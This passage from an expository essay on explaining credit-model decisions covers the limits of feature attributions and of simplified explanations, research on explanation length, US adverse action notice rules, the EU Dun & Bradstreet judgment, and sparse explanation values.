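The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its actual value and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to continue the local behaviour with linear pieces elsewhere, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can do. Like the anchor theorem, this is a worst-case result, and it leaves open whether networks trained on real data behave better.

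Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that feature attributions often don't show how a model's output would change if its input changed. The researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions could identify which direction to change a feature and which features affected the output most. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, perhaps because those networks had learned fairly simple functions. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

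The proposed remedy is to run the model on changed inputs and look at the result. For a group of ten features and a model whose output changes at a limited rate, by the paper's calculation, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a small effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the size of the group. This testing is practical for an auditor with access to the model, but not for an applicant who has only a letter from the lender.

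### Explanations simpler than the model

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that any explanation much simpler than its model must be wrong somewhere. Here an explanation is a function $g$ that gives an output for every possible input, such as a short list of rules that stands in for the whole model. Rao measures complexity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that computes a function. The theorem states that if

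$$K(g)<K(f)-c$$

for a constant $c$ that depends only on the programming language, then $f(x)\neq g(x)$ for at least one input $x$.

The proof is by contradiction. If $g$ matched the model $f$ on every input, the short program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $f$ could not be as complex as assumed.

This limit on compression applies to fewer cases than it may seem, because a network with a billion parameters can compute a simple function. If it has learned exactly the majority rule for 101 votes, "at least 51 votes are yes" is a complete and perfectly accurate explanation. Kolmogorov complexity also can't be computed in general, so one usually can't check how much simpler an explanation is than the model.

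The theorem guarantees only that the explanation and the model disagree on at least one input, which may be one that nobody will ever submit. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter article about Rao's paper, gives the example of a model for retinal scans. A simple explanation could match the model on every realistic scan and differ only on physically impossible combinations of measurements. The article adds that this is reassuring only while the inputs stay similar, since a new group of patients or a new scanner could produce scans on which the explanation and the model disagree.

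The same limitation weakens Rao's conclusion that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error at once. The proof relies on the largest error on any input, so for a yes-or-no model, one mistake among billions of inputs counts as much as a mistake on every input. The three goals could still be compatible if regulators measured error on the cases that arise in practice.

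Rao also notes that an explanation can be simpler if it only has to match the model near one input. Sufficient subsets are even more limited in scope, because they make no prediction for inputs that don't share their values. The original lender's provable subset of job, savings and guarantor correctly predicts the decision for all four kinds of applicant it covers, but makes no prediction for the other 28.

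## Short explanations for people and in credit law

A lender whose model uses five features could list all of them in a letter. A real credit model may use far more, and the usual argument for a short list is that people can't take in a long one. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two.

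Miller was counting *chunks*, though, not features. A chunk is a familiar unit that can hold a lot of detail. Most people can't repeat twelve random letters after hearing them once, but they can if the letters form four well-known abbreviations. The limit also applies to what people remember without looking again, and an applicant can reread a lender's letter. The limit is therefore a better reason to organise an explanation than to shorten it. The complete reason for the lender's approval, a steady job plus at least two of savings, a guarantor and long residence, covers four features and is still easy to remember.

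People also tend to prefer explanations with fewer causes. In experiments that Tania Lombrozo published in 2007, people diagnosed imaginary aliens that had two symptoms. Most preferred one disease that caused both symptoms to two diseases that caused one each, unless the pair was much more probable. The simpler diagnosis still explained both symptoms. If the lender drops the past default from its reasons, however, its letter to the applicant describes a simpler formula than the one it uses.

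### Experiments on length

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 100 methods for producing counterfactual explanations, such as "if you earned \$1,000 more, you would have got the loan". Researchers generally agree that a good counterfactual changes few features, but they argue mostly from intuition. Few give a number, and their limits range from one or two changes to as many as 30. Researchers had tested only 25 of the 100 methods on people, and had compared only 7 with another method.

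In a series of studies from 2020, Förster and colleagues at the University of Ulm varied the number of changes directly and found that people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much higher than those with one. The earlier studies that showed a general benefit from counterfactuals had all used a single change, so they couldn't have detected this difference. Still, ratings measure which explanations people like, and people may learn more from explanations they rate lower.

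Ribeiro and colleagues tested what 26 students with some training in machine learning learned from anchors. The students saw explanations of one or two predictions and then predicted the model's output on new inputs, but could answer "I don't know". They were right more often with anchors than with LIME's weights, and needed less effort. They also made fewer predictions, because an anchor gives no information about inputs it doesn't cover. The two kinds of explanation differ in form as well as length, so the clear limits of a rule may have helped more than its brevity.

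In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some participants could see how the model calculated its answer. Participants predicted a model's output best when it used two features and they could see its workings. But they didn't follow that model's advice more closely, and people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

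Sometimes people need the longer explanation even to predict the model. The structured attention graphs, for example, helped students less when researchers cut them down to the sufficient subsets. A selective list can also mislead people into trusting a model more. Keane and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, which found that explanations can have this effect when they leave out sensitive features such as race and gender.

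### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

US law requires a short explanation when a lender refuses credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must send an *adverse action notice* that gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant of their right to ask for them. If it approves the application, it doesn't have to give reasons, and sending the credit card counts as notice. Adverse action notices make lending more transparent and help protect applicants from discrimination, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

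The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, sets out the details in its official comments. In the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the main points are these:

- The lender must disclose the principal reasons. No number is mandatory, but more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The comment cites no research for this.
- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even if an applicant can't see what a factor such as the age of a car has to do with creditworthiness.
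- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" will do in place of "too short a period of residence".

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose any credit score they used, with up to four key factors that lowered it (five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them). These factors explain the score but don't replace the reasons for the refusal.

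The comments also describe two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, taken either over all applicants or over only those whose total was at or slightly above the passing score.

Suppose our lender refuses someone who has a steady job, savings and a past default, but no guarantor and no long residence. The score is $3+2-2=3$, one point short. The second of the two methods uses applicants who score exactly 4. In the coin-flip population, the two methods give the following results.

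| Feature | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, applicants scoring 4 | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady job | 3 | 1.5 | none | 2.25 | none |
| Savings | 2 | 1 | none | 1 | none |
| Guarantor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long residence | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Past default | −2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Both methods rank the guarantor and the default first and the residence third. If a lender adds up points and the baseline is the average applicant, the shortfall against all applicants is the Shapley value with its sign reversed. So the notice that Regulation B requires is closer to an attribution limited to its largest negative entries than to a sufficient subset.

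The notice could list "guarantor, past default, length of residence". The applicant would not learn from it that the score was one point short, or that changing any one of these three factors would have been enough.

### The withdrawn guidance

A neural network has no column of points to compare with an average. The comments allow any other method that gives substantially similar results, but they don't explain how to apply this to a complicated model.

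The CFPB addressed such models in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that using a complex algorithm didn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it told them not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons don't accurately identify the real ones. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

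The regulation and its official comments still apply, so a lender must give reasons that accurately describe what its system scored, whatever kind of system it is. But the lender no longer has the bureau's explanation of what that means for complex algorithms.

The CFPB has since changed other parts of Regulation B. Its *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises an April 2026 rule that removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because of its results, but mentions no change to the notices. The rule's effective date was July 21, according to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), and two organisations sued over it on October 29, as Rouzer reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). If the rule stands, a notice that mentions length of residence may still alert people to a pattern that harms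 one group, but the pattern alone would no longer violate the regulation.

The advocacy group Better Markets argues that the AI framework of the OCC, a federal bank regulator, ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and to let them correct errors, as Crosman explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). This disclosure is much longer and harder to read than a list of four reasons, but it can help customers find errors in data that the shorter list would leave out.

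### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what a company must explain after an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although the customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case.

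An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

According to the CJEU's press release on its judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that assesses someone's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the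 person may see.

The EU judgment requires an account of how the data counted, whereas Regulation B lets a US lender name the length of residence without explaining its effect. A lender could still give our refused applicant a brief account: "You scored 3 and needed 4. Your job and savings counted for you, and your past default counted against you. A guarantor, a longer residence or a clean record would each have led to approval."

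The last sentence of that letter is a counterfactual explanation. The Court suggested this kind of information but didn't require it. That sentence alone might not satisfy the judgment, because it doesn't describe how the lender used the job and savings.

From November 20, 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive also lets EU borrowers request a clear explanation and a human review of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

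### What would have to change

Watson and colleagues observe that a loan applicant probably cares less about why a credit score has its exact value than about why it falls below the threshold. A provably sufficient subset lists facts that guarantee the refusal, but an applicant who wants approval needs a list of changes that would reverse it, and the two lists can be very different.

Compare the refused applicant with a second one, who has a past default and none of the four helpful features.

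| | Job, savings and a default | Only a default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 3 | −2 |
| A smallest provably sufficient subset for the refusal | No guarantor, no long residence, past default | No job, no savings |
| Score after correcting everything in that subset | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest changes that lead to approval | 1 | 3 |

The first applicant's subset contains three facts, which is longer than the list of changes needed, because correcting any one of them leads to approval. The second applicant's subset is shorter than the list of changes needed. Someone with neither a job nor savings can score at most 3, so those two facts guarantee a refusal. But if this applicant finds a job and builds up savings, the default still counts and the lender refuses again. Adding a guarantor as well would bring the score to 5.

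The sufficient subset is still of some use to the second applicant. It shows that no other improvement can help as long as both facts remain, but it doesn't show what changes would be enough.

A list of changes can be hard to act on. A past default can't be undone, and building up a long residence takes years. Keane and colleagues also cite the objection that a model's features don't correspond neatly to actions people can take. For example, an applicant who takes a job in another city might lose the long residence. Someone who wants to challenge the decision as unfair may also care more about the factors the lender used than about the easiest way to satisfy the lender.

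### Sparse explanation values

Sun and colleagues developed a measure that keeps the two questions apart. They start from a *reference* $r$, a typical applicant whom the model approves, and move features between the reference and the refused applicant $x$. The *sparse explanation value*, or SEV, counts the features that have to move:

$$\mathrm{SEV}^+=\min\{|S| : f(x_S;r_{\bar S})=\text{refuse}\},$$

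$$\mathrm{SEV}^-=\min\{|S| : f(r_S;x_{\bar S})=\text{approve}\}.$$

$\mathrm{SEV}^+$ is the smallest number of the applicant's values that make the model refuse the typical application when they are put into it. This equals the size of a minimum sufficient subset when masked features take their values from the typical application. $\mathrm{SEV}^-$ is the smallest number of the applicant's values that must change to typical ones for the model to approve.

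Most of our lender's approved applicants have each of the four helpful features, and most have no default, so a natural reference has all four features and no default. With this reference, the first refused applicant has an $\mathrm{SEV}^+$ of 3 and an $\mathrm{SEV}^-$ of 1, and the second has an $\mathrm{SEV}^+$ of 2 and an $\mathrm{SEV}^-$ of 3.

Sun and colleagues give an example in which a model rates a person as a high credit risk. The person rents, has only a high-school education and wants a loan of more than \$10,000, while the reference has a mortgage, a bachelor's degree and a smaller loan. Changing the reference's loan amount to the person's is enough to make the reference high-risk, so $\mathrm{SEV}^+$ is 1 and an explanation that cited only the loan amount would be sufficient. But $\mathrm{SEV}^-$ is 2, so the person would still be high-risk after asking for a smaller loan and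 would be refused again.

Both values are often low, even for models that use many features. Sun and colleagues tested four ordinary models on the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features. The average $\mathrm{SEV}^+$ was between 1.00 and 1.10, and the average $\mathrm{SEV}^-$ between 1.29 and 1.74. Explanations were longer for home equity loans, where a model built from decision trees had an average $\mathrm{SEV}^-$ of about 4.

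One can also train a model to have low values by penalising it whenever a single feature isn't enough. For a neural network that predicts income from census data, this reduced the average $\mathrm{SEV}^+$ from 2.97 to 1.01, while accuracy fell from 86% to 84%. Training took two to three times as long.

A low $\mathrm{SEV}^+$ may reflect the choice of reference more than the applicant. Suppose the lender's reference were instead someone with only a job and a long residence, who scores exactly 4 and would be refused after losing a single point. The first applicant's $\mathrm{SEV}^+$ would then fall from 3 to 1, with no change in the model or the application.

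Training can exploit this. For a linear model with weights $\beta_j$, Sun and colleagues prove that the volume of inputs with an $\mathrm{SEV}^+$ of 2 or more is proportional to

$$\prod_j\left|\frac{g(r)}{\beta_j}\right|,$$

where $g(r)$ is the distance between the reference's score and the threshold. One of their training methods makes this product small, and an easy way to do that is to move the typical applicant close to refusal. The explanations get shorter because almost anything unusual now tips the decision.

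$\mathrm{SEV}^-$ also depends on the reference, since it only considers changes to typical values. Sun and colleagues see this as an advantage, citing a 2023 study by Eoin Delaney and colleagues which found that people who make up their own counterfactuals tend to produce typical members of the other class rather than borderline cases. But the explanation may describe a larger change than necessary. An applicant who needs another \$500 in savings may learn only that the typical amount, perhaps \$10,000 more, would be enough.

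Explanations that use typical values can also hide a model's odd behaviour. Sun and colleagues compared $\mathrm{SEV}^-$ with DiCE, which searches more freely for counterfactuals, on a model that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. For one person, the DiCE explanation was that the prediction would be more favourable if the number of juvenile crimes rose from 1 to 5. The $\mathrm{SEV}^-$ explanation was that it would be more favourable with one prior crime instead of two. Sun and colleagues call the DiCE explanation nonsensical. It is nonsensical as advice, but it shows that the model gives a more favourable prediction for more crimes, which anyone checking the model would want to know.

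A third version of the measure, *restricted SEV*, counts only changes to permitted features, so that an explanation doesn't involve changing a person's age. When Sun and colleagues excluded age and sex from the explanations of a linear model for reoffending, 34% of the high-risk predictions could no longer be reversed by any permitted change. Training the model for short explanations reduced this share to 3%, and accuracy fell from 68% to 65%.

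They acknowledge that excluding features can conceal bias. In US credit decisions, excluding them could also break the law if the restricted explanation replaced the official notice. Some credit scoring systems may lawfully consider age, and Regulation B doesn't let a lender leave out a principal reason just because the applicant can't change it.
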